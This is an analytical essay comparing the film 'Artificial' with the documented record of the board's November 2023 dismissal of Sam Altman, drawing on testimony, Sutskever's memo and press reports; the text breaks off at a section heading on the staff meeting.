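Sutskever had thought about the dangers of AI from the beginning. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, he argued that the laboratory should become less open about its science as it came closer to building AI. The Atlantic's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*, an extract from Hao's book, says that for years he spent most of his time making the systems more capable, but that by the summer of 2023 he was spending half of it on safety.

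In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. According to WIRED, Sutskever testified that this was the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term."

Gohil describes a man who gradually becomes frightened of a technology he has given much of his life to, and who is torn between that fear and loyalty to his colleagues. This matches the record well, though Sutskever still spent half his time building the technology. He never concluded that nobody should make AGI, and after leaving OpenAI he founded a company to make something more powerful. He thought the outcome depended on how people built AGI and who was in charge, which is why his worries about the technology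 and about Altman are so hard to separate.

### Why he wanted Altman out

Hao reports that before the dismissal, Sutskever told three board members that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI," a remark quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* The remark combines the two worries, because it is about safety and the danger he had in mind was Altman.

Sutskever's testimony at the 2026 trial was similar. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal," including safe AGI. According to WIRED, his reason was that executives in such an environment "don't have the correct information." Toner's video testimony, reported in Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026), had much the same emphasis. She said that Sutskever's decision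 to confide in her was a starting point for Altman's removal, and she described a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and resistance to oversight rather than a single cause.

He also had a personal grievance. Bloomberg reported the day after the dismissal that OpenAI had reduced Sutskever's responsibilities in October 2023, following friction with Altman and Brockman. Other reporting linked this to Altman's promotion of Jakub Pachocki, a younger researcher who had led the work on GPT-4, to a position that rivalled Sutskever's. The sworn evidence partly supports this. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a lawyer for OpenAI asks him about a section of his memo on "pitting Jakub against Ilya," and he explains that Altman was telling the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run.

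Wounded pride can't fully explain Sutskever's actions, because by his own testimony he was considering Altman's removal long before Pachocki's promotion. He said he had been considering it for at least a year, which dates the idea to around the release of ChatGPT in autumn 2022, or earlier. He objected to the word "planning" because he hadn't thought a removal feasible until directors began to leave the board.

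Pride may still explain the timing. The votes had been available since the end of March 2023, but Sutskever approached Toner only in October, the month his own role was reduced. He may have needed time to be sure of the others' support. But the demotion is the most obvious new event of that autumn, so it probably played some part.

Some press reports of the trial make Sutskever's preparations sound longer than they were. Reuters and CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* say that he spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says only that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Sutskever's deposition supports the Bloomberg Government account. He testified that the independent directors asked him for screenshots after they had already discussed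 Altman with him. If the film shows him secretly assembling a dossier over many months, it will be closer to the Reuters and CTech accounts than to his testimony.

Of these motives, the film certainly keeps the alarm about safety. It also keeps the distrust, though Sutskever apparently comes to it late. Reviews don't mention Pachocki or the demotion, so it is not yet clear whether the film includes them. The filmmakers may have been tempted to leave them out, because a hero who acts for humanity is easier to admire if his rival hasn't just been promoted.

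The long wait is the hardest detail to reconcile with the character critics describe. The A.V. Club says the film's Sutskever is so painfully earnest that he can't lie, even with the company's future at stake. The real Sutskever could at least keep a secret. He sent his memo about Altman only to the independent directors, and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear." He also sent it as a disappearing email, out of a general worry that it might leak.

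He also testified that after Toner published an article in October 2023, which he remembered as praising OpenAI's rival Anthropic, he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. At one point he supported the idea. According to Hagey's chronology, he had by then already sounded out Toner about Altman. His support may have been sincere, since he thought the article close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. Even so, he was discussing Toner's removal with Altman while hoping she would help remove Altman.

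### Prometheus and Microsoft

The film's dialogue suggests another motive, related to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Strange (2026), in *I Just Saw the Forbidden Sam Altman Movie*, quotes an exchange about Prometheus, who in Greek myth steals fire from the gods and gives it to people. "Prometheus wasn't afraid of fire," says Garfield's Altman. Borisov's Sutskever replies that Prometheus "didn't have to make a deal with Microsoft" to do it.

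In the two-line joke, Altman treats his friend Sutskever's objection as fear of the technology, and Sutskever answers that he objects to what accepting the money entails. In Bautista's plot summary, too, misgivings about the pursuit of profit lead to the dismissal.

The exchange has no known source, so Rich probably invented it, as screenwriters may. The motive is more doubtful than the wording, because Sutskever defended the turn to investors at the trial. According to WIRED, he said that OpenAI needed "a lot of dollars" for a computer as big as the human brain, that donations had brought only reasonable success, and that the consensus favored a for-profit company. He compared the effect of more computing to the difference between an ant and a cat. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he told the judge. Wang quotes him saying that OpenAI's mission "is larger than the structure."

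Sutskever owned about $7 billion of OpenAI when he said this, and the statement helped the company's defence against Musk, so it deserves some scepticism. But in his 2017 email he discussed the terms of a for-profit company without objecting to the principle. He could also have accepted Microsoft's money in 2019 and come to dislike its effect on the company by 2023. If the exchange comes late in the film, it could fairly express that regret. It would be a weak account of why he voted to dismiss Altman, because his own explanations are about Altman's honesty.

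Credible observers shared Rich's reading of the dispute as one about commerce. On the fourth day of the crisis, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) used *20th November 2023* to recommend Hao and Warzel's article, which he thought strongly supported the theory that the dismissal came from disagreement over speed to market and safety. That was the best explanation available to outsiders that week. The emphasis on honesty became much stronger as the participants testified, after filming had ended.

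### A convincing innocent or an idea

Admirers of the performance mostly praise its innocence. The A.V. Club says this quality gives the part more depth than Borisov's stoic face first suggests, along with an impatient energy that explains the character's lack of social grace. Strange, who calls Sutskever the hero, sees "heartbreaking naiveté and honesty" but also the cold calculation that building AGI requires.

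ScreenAnarchy takes the opposite view and blames the script. Its critic sees one trait in Sutskever, a fixed concentration on the task, which focuses first on the beauty of the invention and later on the catastrophe it may cause. Early on, Borisov plays a milder Sheldon Cooper, the socially inept physicist of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. In the second half, according to the review, nothing distinctive remains except "an abstract idea of personified idealism."

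These judgements are compatible, because an actor can be touching in an underwritten part. The record partly supports the complaint about the script. Sutskever had doubts as early as 2017, his friendship with Brockman broke down, he had a younger rival, and he waited a long time for the right board. Critics report none of these details, and including them would have made the film more accurate and Sutskever a fuller character.

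Strange's mixture of naivety and calculation comes closest to Sutskever as he appears in the deposition. He could count votes and keep a secret for months, yet he told the lawyers that he had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly about Altman's dismissal either way. He also said he now thinks that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that a saint would find it very hard to reach that position.

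## The reasons for dismissing Altman

OpenAI's directors gave the public one reason for dismissing Altman but no example. In the 17 November announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," and that this hindered the board's work.

Taken literally, the charge concerns only what Altman told the directors, not fraud, dangerous products or cruelty to staff. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to employees the next day that the cause was a breakdown in communication, and that malfeasance and OpenAI's financial, safety and security practices had played no part. But Lightcap was not a director and knew only what the directors had been willing to tell him.

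Toner gave several examples in a podcast interview in May 2024, Hagey added more in *The Optimist* a year later, and witnesses in Musk's lawsuit described others under oath.

Altman has mostly replied with a general denial. In May 2024 he said that he "respectfully but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo named four witnesses (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley) who had sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman answered that he didn't know what they had said but didn't agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reports. He told the court he believed he was honest and trustworthy (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When Molo put it to him that business associates had called him a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that," Bloomberg Government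 reports.

A blanket denial is hard to test. On several of the charges, OpenAI or the directors who joined after the crisis have given more useful replies.

### What the Sutskever memos contain

Reports differ on the length of the memos. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that the one about Altman had 52 pages, while the *New Yorker* described a dossier of about 70. Sutskever also sent the independent directors a separate memo criticising Brockman, so the magazine most likely counted both, which would make the second memo about 18 pages long. Nobody has confirmed this, and Musk's lawyers complained at the deposition that they had never received a copy of the Brockman memo.

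The *New Yorker* also obtained papers by Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions them together with Sutskever's memos. Amodei's papers are separate from those memos, and he had left OpenAI almost three years before the dismissal.

The memo about Altman begins by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever then presents episodes under headings, with screenshots. According to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, one section is about a lie Altman allegedly told Murati about a safety review. Another is about people he allegedly pitted against each other, including Murati and Daniela Amodei. The memo also covers a dispute in which Daniela's brother, Dario, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought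 those demands were unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

Most of the episodes raised at the deposition concern Altman's treatment of his executives, not his reports to the board. Sutskever testified that he wanted to "paint a picture" from many small pieces of evidence. That is a reasonable way to show a pattern if the pieces are sound, but he had checked very few of them.

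The worst example is Sutskever's claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran until 2019, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Toner repeated the claim in her podcast interview and added that managers at Loopt, Altman's first company, had twice asked its board to dismiss him.

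Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, denied in May 2024 that it had fired Altman. He wrote that the partners had asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI, and that Altman agreed to leave Y Combinator. Graham isn't neutral, since he had picked Altman to run Y Combinator and admires him, but unlike Sutskever, he knew about the departure firsthand.

Sutskever also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him that too, and when a lawyer asked why he hadn't checked with Brockman, he said it hadn't occurred to him. In the memo he suggested people the directors might question, including the research managers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had followed up on this.

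Under questioning, Sutskever said that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he withdrew none of the accusations. At the trial seven months later, he confirmed that he had written the memo and that it described a consistent pattern of lying. The accusations still need support from someone who witnessed the events.

### What the directors heard about safety

Murati has since given that support for one episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI announced this faster and cheaper version of its main model on 6 November 2023. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new models before release. According to Hagey, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go through the panel. She checked with Jason Kwon, who oversaw legal matters, and he was confused about where Altman had got that idea.

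Futurism reports that Murati testified to the same effect, so there is sworn, first-hand evidence that Altman told her something false. It is less certain that he lied, because he could have misunderstood Kwon. The episode also doesn't illustrate the board's published charge, because Murati was not a director.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Molo went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, but his opinion rested on facts that Molo had asked him to assume. Sutskever, who had put the accusation in writing, testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the panel or whether Altman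 had wanted it to.

The directors also had a grievance about safety that did not depend on Murati. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

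On one such occasion, described by Hagey, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the joint panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked to see the documents and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased model in India without the panel's approval. The directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a long board meeting and asked about it.

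Altman may not have been at fault for the omission about the India test. His claim about the three approvals best illustrates the board's public charge, because it was a false statement about safety, made to the directors themselves, that Toner could check. He could only defend it as carelessness. A busy chief executive might honestly believe that a panel had approved three things when it had approved one, but the directors would still have had reason to double-check what he told them next.

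### ChatGPT and the start-up fund

Toner's best-known example is that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She repeated the point under oath, telling the court that she was used to the board not hearing about things, Daily Journal reports. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is a partisan witness, since she works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, but OpenAI has not seriously disputed that the board learned about ChatGPT this way. "The board" here can only mean the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and obviously knew about ChatGPT.

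Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, answered Toner in *The Economist* in May 2024. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Hao and Warzel's article for *The Atlantic* supports them. OpenAI's leaders called the launch a "low-key research preview". When employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000, but it reached a million users in five days.

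Altman didn't expect the chatbot's release to be a historic event, so he was hardly concealing one. But directors responsible for safety oversight could still expect to hear about it before the company released a chatbot to the public. The episode is decent evidence that Altman kept the board poorly informed, but weak evidence that he lied to it. It also happened a year before the board dismissed him.

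The charge about the OpenAI Startup Fund is better supported. The fund invests in young AI companies and had $175 million, according to Entrepreneur. Toner said Altman never told the board that he owned the fund, although he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Hagey reports that a director first learned of a problem in the summer of 2023 by overhearing a conversation at a dinner party. OpenAI's executives first told the directors that the arrangement was for tax reasons, and later that it had been the quickest way to set up the fund.

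OpenAI gave the second explanation publicly in February 2024. It said it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and it transferred control of the fund to another partner the following month. It also said that Altman took no fees or profits. If that is right, he wasn't secretly enriching himself. But he controlled a large fund that carried OpenAI's name, and he should have told the directors, particularly while he was assuring them that he had no conflict of interest.

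Molo raised a similar problem at the trial. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning that he had an indirect interest. OpenAI's website described this interest as a stake held through a Y Combinator fund that had made a small investment. Again, the money was minor by Altman's standards. He could argue that he had told the truth because he held no shares himself, but his answer would still have left a listener believing something that was not quite true.

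### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper for policymakers on how governments and AI companies can make their promises believable. They praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot Claude and contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. Altman objected that a director should not publish such criticism while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI.

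Altman had a case for removing Helen Toner from the board, since even Sutskever disapproved of the article she had co-written. If Altman had openly asked the board to remove her, the request would not have been grounds for accusing him of dishonesty.

Toner's complaint is that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. In Hagey's version, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner obviously had to leave, when McCauley had said no such thing. The sworn evidence doesn't settle this, because Sutskever couldn't remember the specifics of his conversation with Altman.

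In December 2023 the *New Yorker* quoted a person familiar with Altman's thinking, who said that Altman had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board. In March 2024 Altman apologised publicly, writing that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter with more "grace and care". He thus admits that he tried to remove her and did it badly, but not that he lied.

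The press made much of the paper during the crisis because it gave the dispute a visible beginning. Toner thinks its importance was exaggerated. She says the quarrel over it happened in late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman. The quarrel therefore can't have been the original cause, but it probably hardened their opinion, because McCauley knew what she had and hadn't said, and this time the directors didn't have to rely on anyone's screenshots.

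### The executives' complaints

According to Toner, the decisive change came in October, when two executives began telling the directors about their own experiences with Altman. They described a toxic atmosphere and used the phrase "psychological abuse". They said he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI and that they did not believe he would change. They also sent screenshots. Toner didn't name the executives in the interview, but the description fits Sutskever and Murati. She said both had since tried to play down what they told the directors.

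Murati's testimony that Altman contradicted himself, undermined her and created chaos is milder in tone than "psychological abuse", but it describes similar conduct.

One section of Sutskever's memo concerns "subtle retaliation" against Murati after she criticised Altman. This seems to refer to events that Hagey describes. For weeks after the criticism, Altman brought the head of human resources, Diane Yoon, to his private meetings with Murati, until Murati told him she did not intend to take her criticisms to the board. Altman may have been intimidating her, or clumsily trying to handle a grievance properly. Yoon attended the meetings and could have told Sutskever which it looked like, but he never asked her.

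It is also unclear whether both executives wanted Altman gone. Murati testified that she wanted him to stay as chief executive. Sutskever testified, according to Reuters, that he had discussed Altman's removal with her "for a long time". Both accounts could be true if Sutskever did most of the talking. In that case, some of the harshest judgements that Toner attributes to both executives may have come from Sutskever alone.

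McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", including repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. She described a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Her remark helps explain how complaints about the treatment of executives led to a public statement about candour. The directors worked part-time and depended on Altman for most of what they knew about the company. If he told two executives opposite things, the directors had no reason to think they were getting the accurate version.

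Taylor and Summers disagree, writing in *The Economist* that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman forthcoming and consistently collegial with his managers. They had seen far more of him than the old board did in the same length of time. But Altman had just lost his job over this complaint, so he had a strong reason to be on his best behaviour.

### Q*

On 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI announced Altman's return, Reuters reported a more dramatic explanation for his dismissal. Two unnamed sources said that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was linked to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a system that could solve mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources described the letter as one item on a longer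 list of grievances.

The theory spread quickly, and Altman had unintentionally helped it. At a summit in San Francisco the day before his dismissal, he said he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance". In an interview with *The Verge* a week after the report, he called it an "unfortunate leak", which suggested that real information had leaked.

Q* was a real project, which OpenAI later renamed Strawberry. In September 2024 the company released the resulting model as o1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The method turned out to be very important, but there is hardly any evidence that it had anything to do with Altman's dismissal. *The Verge* reported on the same day as Reuters that, according to its own source, the board had never received such a letter and the company's research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

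Toner didn't mention Q* in her interview, which alone proves little because she said there were examples she couldn't share. But none of the memo sections that came up in Sutskever's deposition is about Q* either, and saying that Altman was not candid would be a very odd way to explain a dismissal over a frightening invention. Sutskever was a director, and The Information reported that his own research had led to the breakthrough, so the board would not have needed a letter to find out about it.

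Nobody who has seen *Artificial* has mentioned Q* so far, though a screenwriter could easily be tempted to include it because it gives the board a secret and a deadline.

### Safety against profit

Emmett Shear denied the simple version of the theory that Altman was dismissed because he wanted growth and the directors wanted caution. On his first day as interim chief executive, Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He also wrote that he would not have accepted the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

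Shear had spoken to the directors, so his denial carries some weight. But he was trying to calm a company whose staff were threatening to leave. *The Verge* reported the next day that he had told people he would not stay unless the board could clearly explain its reasons to him. The directors seem to have ruled out one explanation without yet giving him satisfactory evidence of their actual reasons.

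His word "specific" also matters, because no witness has described a vote on whether to delay a product, with the independent directors on one side and Altman on the other. Toner's 2024 account contains no such dispute. Her complaint about safety was that she couldn't find out what was going on. McCauley's testimony was much the same. She worried whether the nonprofit's board had any real control over the commercial company when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Sutskever, too, objected to Altman's conduct partly because he thought it an obstacle to safe AGI. For all three, honesty mattered so much because of safety. A board can work with a chief executive who wants to move faster than it does if it gets accurate information and can say no.

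Some testimony supports the story of a company turning towards profit. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the court that the company became less focused on research and more on products during her years there. She also thought that the directors appointed after the crisis had less experience of safety than those they replaced. But she was an employee with no part in the decision, and her evidence is about the company's general direction. The commercial pressure was real and probably made the directors more anxious, but that does not show that they dismissed Altman for commercial success, and nobody who voted has said so.

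### The WilmerHale review

For the new board, Taylor and Summers formed a committee to have the crisis investigated, interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, according to an update OpenAI (2023) posted on 8 December. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the end of the investigation on 8 March 2024, restored Altman's seat on the board and published a summary of a few paragraphs.

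In that summary, OpenAI reported that the old board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of worries about the safety or security of products, the speed of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The lawyers found that the announcement of 17 November had given the directors' reasons accurately. They also found that the directors had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and had not foreseen the upheaval that followed. The lawyers concluded that the board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

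Both sides can take comfort from this. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024), and its members could say that they had been truthful about their motives. Altman's supporters could say that an independent firm had looked at everything and found nothing that required his dismissal. That is a low standard, however, because directors may replace a chief executive they no longer trust even if nothing he has done requires it.

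The published summary states that the directors sincerely believed Altman had not been candid, but it leaves out the main point, which is whether they were right. It does not mention GPT-4's approvals, the start-up fund or what Altman said to Sutskever about McCauley. The lawyers must have formed a view on at least some of these, since OpenAI wrote that they had evaluated the issues brought to the old board's attention.

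A full report might have answered such questions, but one may not exist. OODA Loop reported at the time that the lawyers had "submitted their report" and that OpenAI was publishing only a summary. In that summary, however, OpenAI mentions only that the firm "briefed" the committee several times. The *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that no written report had come out, which surprised many executives and employees. Altman told the magazine that directors who joined later had received oral briefings on the findings. A person involved disputed this.

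A company that expects lawsuits may have an ordinary reason not to write such a report, since opposing lawyers could demand to see it. Musk had sued OpenAI eight days before the review ended. But without a report, outsiders cannot check the summary, and some directors may have had to rely on what colleagues told them. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

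### The Altman of the film

Garfield's Altman lies easily and doesn't take safety seriously. The final trailer, released in November, shows both traits. In one scene, his team begs him to pay more attention to the dangers of AI while he plays Candy Crush on his phone. In another, he exclaims, "I'm not a scientist!" In *Sam Altman Can’t Stop Lying in the Explosive Final Trailer for ‘Artificial’*, Strange (2026) writes that the line undercuts the idea that Altman is an AI engineer and not just a gifted salesman.

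The line is fair enough, since the real Altman studied computer science at Stanford for two years before leaving to start Loopt and has never been a researcher. Judging only from the trailer, the film's Altman might be dodging a question he ought to be able to answer, or he might be making the reasonable point that he needs Sutskever.

The Candy Crush scene appears to be invented, and it changes the accusation from dishonesty to negligence. Toner and Murati complained that Altman told people untrue things about safety procedures, not that the procedures bored him. The audience can see at once that a man who can't look up from his phone is negligent, but it is much harder to catch someone who tells the directors that a panel has approved three features when it has approved one.

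The scene may represent criticism from other people. When Jan Leike, Sutskever's partner in the superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Employees like him had good reason to feel that Altman wasn't listening. But those complaints became public six months after the dismissal, and they are about priorities. If the film presents them as the board's reason, it replaces a dispute over honesty with one over speed, and WilmerHale specifically rejected speed as the explanation.

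The film certainly dramatizes the general charge in the record, that Altman habitually lies and manipulates people. On that point it matches the record, since four people have said something similar under oath. Critics and trailers haven't revealed whether the film's Altman misinforms the directors about safety reviews, hides his ownership of the fund or tries to get Toner off the board. The film may include all three, so the label for each remains "cannot yet be told". Rich had plenty of material for such scenes, since Toner's interview and Hagey's book both came out before filming.

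The reasons that have emerged describe Altman's character more than specific things he did. That suits a film that follows him for years before the crisis, because the audience can watch him deceive people and won't need the board to explain itself. The real directors, however, knew of many small incidents, most of which had an innocent explanation, and had to persuade 770 employees who had mostly seen Altman at his best.

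### Whether the portrait is fair

Nobody has reported a scene in which the film's Altman answers the charges. The A.V. Club finds that Guadagnino and Rich "do not take a kind view" of a man who has gambled everything on speed over safety. Rich does give him some arguments, such as his line about Prometheus and fire, but they defend his ambition, not his honesty. The real Altman could also point out that the board never let him respond to the accusations, that he apologised for how he treated Toner, and that Sutskever hadn't checked much of the evidence. An audience that knew this might still side with the board, but less readily.

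The A.V. Club's critic likes the film's severity. She calls its Altman a manipulative Bond villain and also believes that the film "seeks to correct the record" about him. These descriptions fit together awkwardly, because Bond films make little attempt at accuracy. She presumably means that Altman's public image had been too flattering and that the film exposes the private dealing behind it. Testimony from 2026 supports her on that.

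Albergotti (2026), in *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama*, makes the same comparison and complains that the film looks like a Bond film without James Bond, less interesting than what really happened. He was judging a trailer a month before the premiere, and trailers make every film look more like a thriller. But he noticed that the trailer appeared on the day OpenAI became the first AI company to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. He took the coincidence as a sign of something the trailer leaves out, that the company has both great achievements and a terrible reputation. Altman's success is a large part of the case for him and of why so many people wanted him back.

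Albergotti is right about Bond, at least as far as the board's charges go. A Bond villain lies to carry out a plan, but the lies that witnesses attribute to Altman are mostly small, and some were bound to be discovered. Murati learned the truth about the safety panel by asking Kwon one question, and McCauley could recognize a false account of her own words as soon as she heard it. People who lie like this often want to avoid an argument in the moment. That would be a serious fault in someone running OpenAI, though a more ordinary one than villainy.

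ScreenAnarchy's critic also finds the script too simple, complaining that even supposedly clever characters are made stupid so that nobody can miss the message. She makes an exception for Garfield, who in her view turns a thinly written Altman into a convincing and flawed human being, with a natural charm that makes you want him to love you. If she is right, the performance is closer to the record than the writing. Toner said that Altman could always find some innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, and for years the directors accepted these explanations, which they would not have done if he had been an obvious villain.

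## The dismissal on 17 November 2023

Most of the exact times for that Friday come from a short chronology that Greg Brockman, one of the two men who lost positions that day, posted on X that evening on behalf of himself and Altman. He was not neutral, but no director seems to have disputed his times. *The New York Times* filled in much of the rest in a December 2023 reconstruction. All times here are Pacific.

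| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday afternoon | Four directors vote on a 15-minute video call | *The New York Times* |
| Thursday night | Sutskever texts Altman, asking to talk at noon on Friday | Brockman |
| Friday, about noon | The directors dismiss Altman on Google Meet | Brockman, *The New York Times* |
| 12:19 pm | Sutskever texts Brockman, asking for a quick call | Brockman |
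| 12:23 pm | Sutskever sends Brockman a Google Meet link | Brockman |
| About 12:30 pm | OpenAI publishes the announcement | Press reports |
| 1:46 pm | Altman posts that he loved his time at OpenAI | Time of the post |
| Afternoon | Sutskever answers questions at a staff meeting | Press reports |
| 4:09 pm | Brockman posts his resignation | Time of the post |
| 8:42 pm | Brockman posts his chronology | Time of the post |
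| Night | Three senior researchers resign | Press reports |

### The last day of secrecy

Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview that the directors told almost nobody in advance apart from their lawyers, because they feared Altman would stop them. Their majority was fragile, as Sutskever changed sides the following Monday after three days of pressure. A week of pressure before the vote might well have prevented it.

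This argument is much weaker for the hours after the vote. The directors had decided by Thursday evening and had until noon on Friday to prepare for the consequences. They used some of that time to recruit Murati as interim chief executive. They could also have told Microsoft, briefed the other senior executives or written a fuller explanation. A leak on Thursday night might still have frightened Sutskever into withdrawing. But Altman was bound to start lobbying as soon as he heard, and by keeping the decision from everyone else, the directors left nobody ready to answer him.

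### The call to Las Vegas

Altman was in Las Vegas for the city's new Formula One race. He told the comedian Trevor Noah in a podcast interview that December that he took the call in his hotel room, and *The New York Times* also places him in a luxury hotel. Some accounts have him watching the Grand Prix when he was dismissed, but the race did not start until Saturday night, the day after.

Altman expected to talk to Sutskever alone. When he joined, he saw Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo as well. Of the six directors, only Brockman was missing. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would be out very soon. According to *The New York Times*, his eyes widened and he asked, "How can I help?" The directors urged him to support the interim chief executive, and he promised that he would, but he changed his mind within hours.

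Nobody has published the exact length of the call. If it began at noon and ended before Sutskever texted Brockman, it lasted at most 19 minutes, and the little that anyone has reported from it would take only two or three. According to early press reports, Altman had five to ten minutes' warning before the announcement, while Brockman's timeline suggests he had closer to half an hour. The two accounts are compatible if the call started late or if the reporters counted from its end. Either way, Altman had no chance to answer the accusations before the public read about them.

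Altman's offer of help may have misled the directors into expecting the calm handover they were hoping for. He may also have meant it, since someone fired without warning can easily say something polite and only later realise how angry he is.

### The notice to Microsoft

Accounts differ more on how much warning Microsoft received. Charles Duhigg reported in the *New Yorker* in December 2023 that an OpenAI executive phoned Satya Nadella at around 11:30, during his weekly meeting with senior leaders, to say that the board would announce Altman's dismissal within twenty minutes. Axios had reported during the crisis that Microsoft learned of the dismissal only a minute before everyone else.

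Duhigg's times don't fit Brockman's. If the announcement had gone out twenty minutes after 11:30, it would have come before Altman knew. The explanation is probably that the call to Nadella came later than Duhigg's "around" suggests, or that the announcement was delayed. The one-minute version may come from someone at Microsoft who heard after Nadella did. On any of these accounts, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, got less than an hour's notice and no chance to comment.

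The directors had no legal duty to consult Microsoft, but they needed its goodwill, because OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. Nadella could also offer Altman and the staff jobs at Microsoft, as he did that weekend.

The timing of the announcement made things worse. It came at about 3:30 pm in New York, half an hour before the stock market closed, and Microsoft's shares ended the day down 1.7 per cent. Companies usually hold news like this until trading ends, and the directors could have spared Microsoft some of the embarrassment by waiting until then. In public Nadella was calm, and wrote that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team."

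### Brockman

The directors treated Brockman differently from Altman, and probably thought they were treating him well. On the 12:23 call, they told him that he was off the board but vital to the company and would remain president. They wrote in the announcement that he "will be stepping down as chairman of the board" and would stay on, reporting to the chief executive.

This wording was misleading, in an announcement that also criticised Altman's candour. The other directors had removed Brockman from the board, and he had not agreed to stay at the company. By his account, OpenAI published the announcement at around the time he was hearing the news, so he had almost no time to agree to anything.

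The plan also had little chance of working. Brockman would have reported to Murati, who, according to Hagey's *The Optimist*, had complained that his closeness to Altman made it impossible for her to do her job. Many employees had asked Altman to rein Brockman in, so the directors had some reason to put him under a manager who would. But they asked him to accept this within minutes of losing his chairmanship and his closest ally. His old friend Sutskever gave him the news.

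Brockman resigned less than four hours later. In a message to staff, which he also posted on X, he recalled starting OpenAI in his apartment eight years earlier and wrote, "based on today's news, i quit." He wished them well and repeated his belief in safe AGI. He did not attack the board or ask anyone to follow him.

Greg Brockman's resignation hurt the directors more than a hostile message would have. Until he resigned at 4:09 pm, they could still present Altman's dismissal as a change of chief executive that left the rest of the leadership in place. His departure meant they had lost two founders in one afternoon, just after announcing that the second would stay. Employees who knew nothing about the accusations could see that a man who had worked with Altman for years either did not believe them or did not think them serious enough to justify the dismissal.

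### The staff meeting

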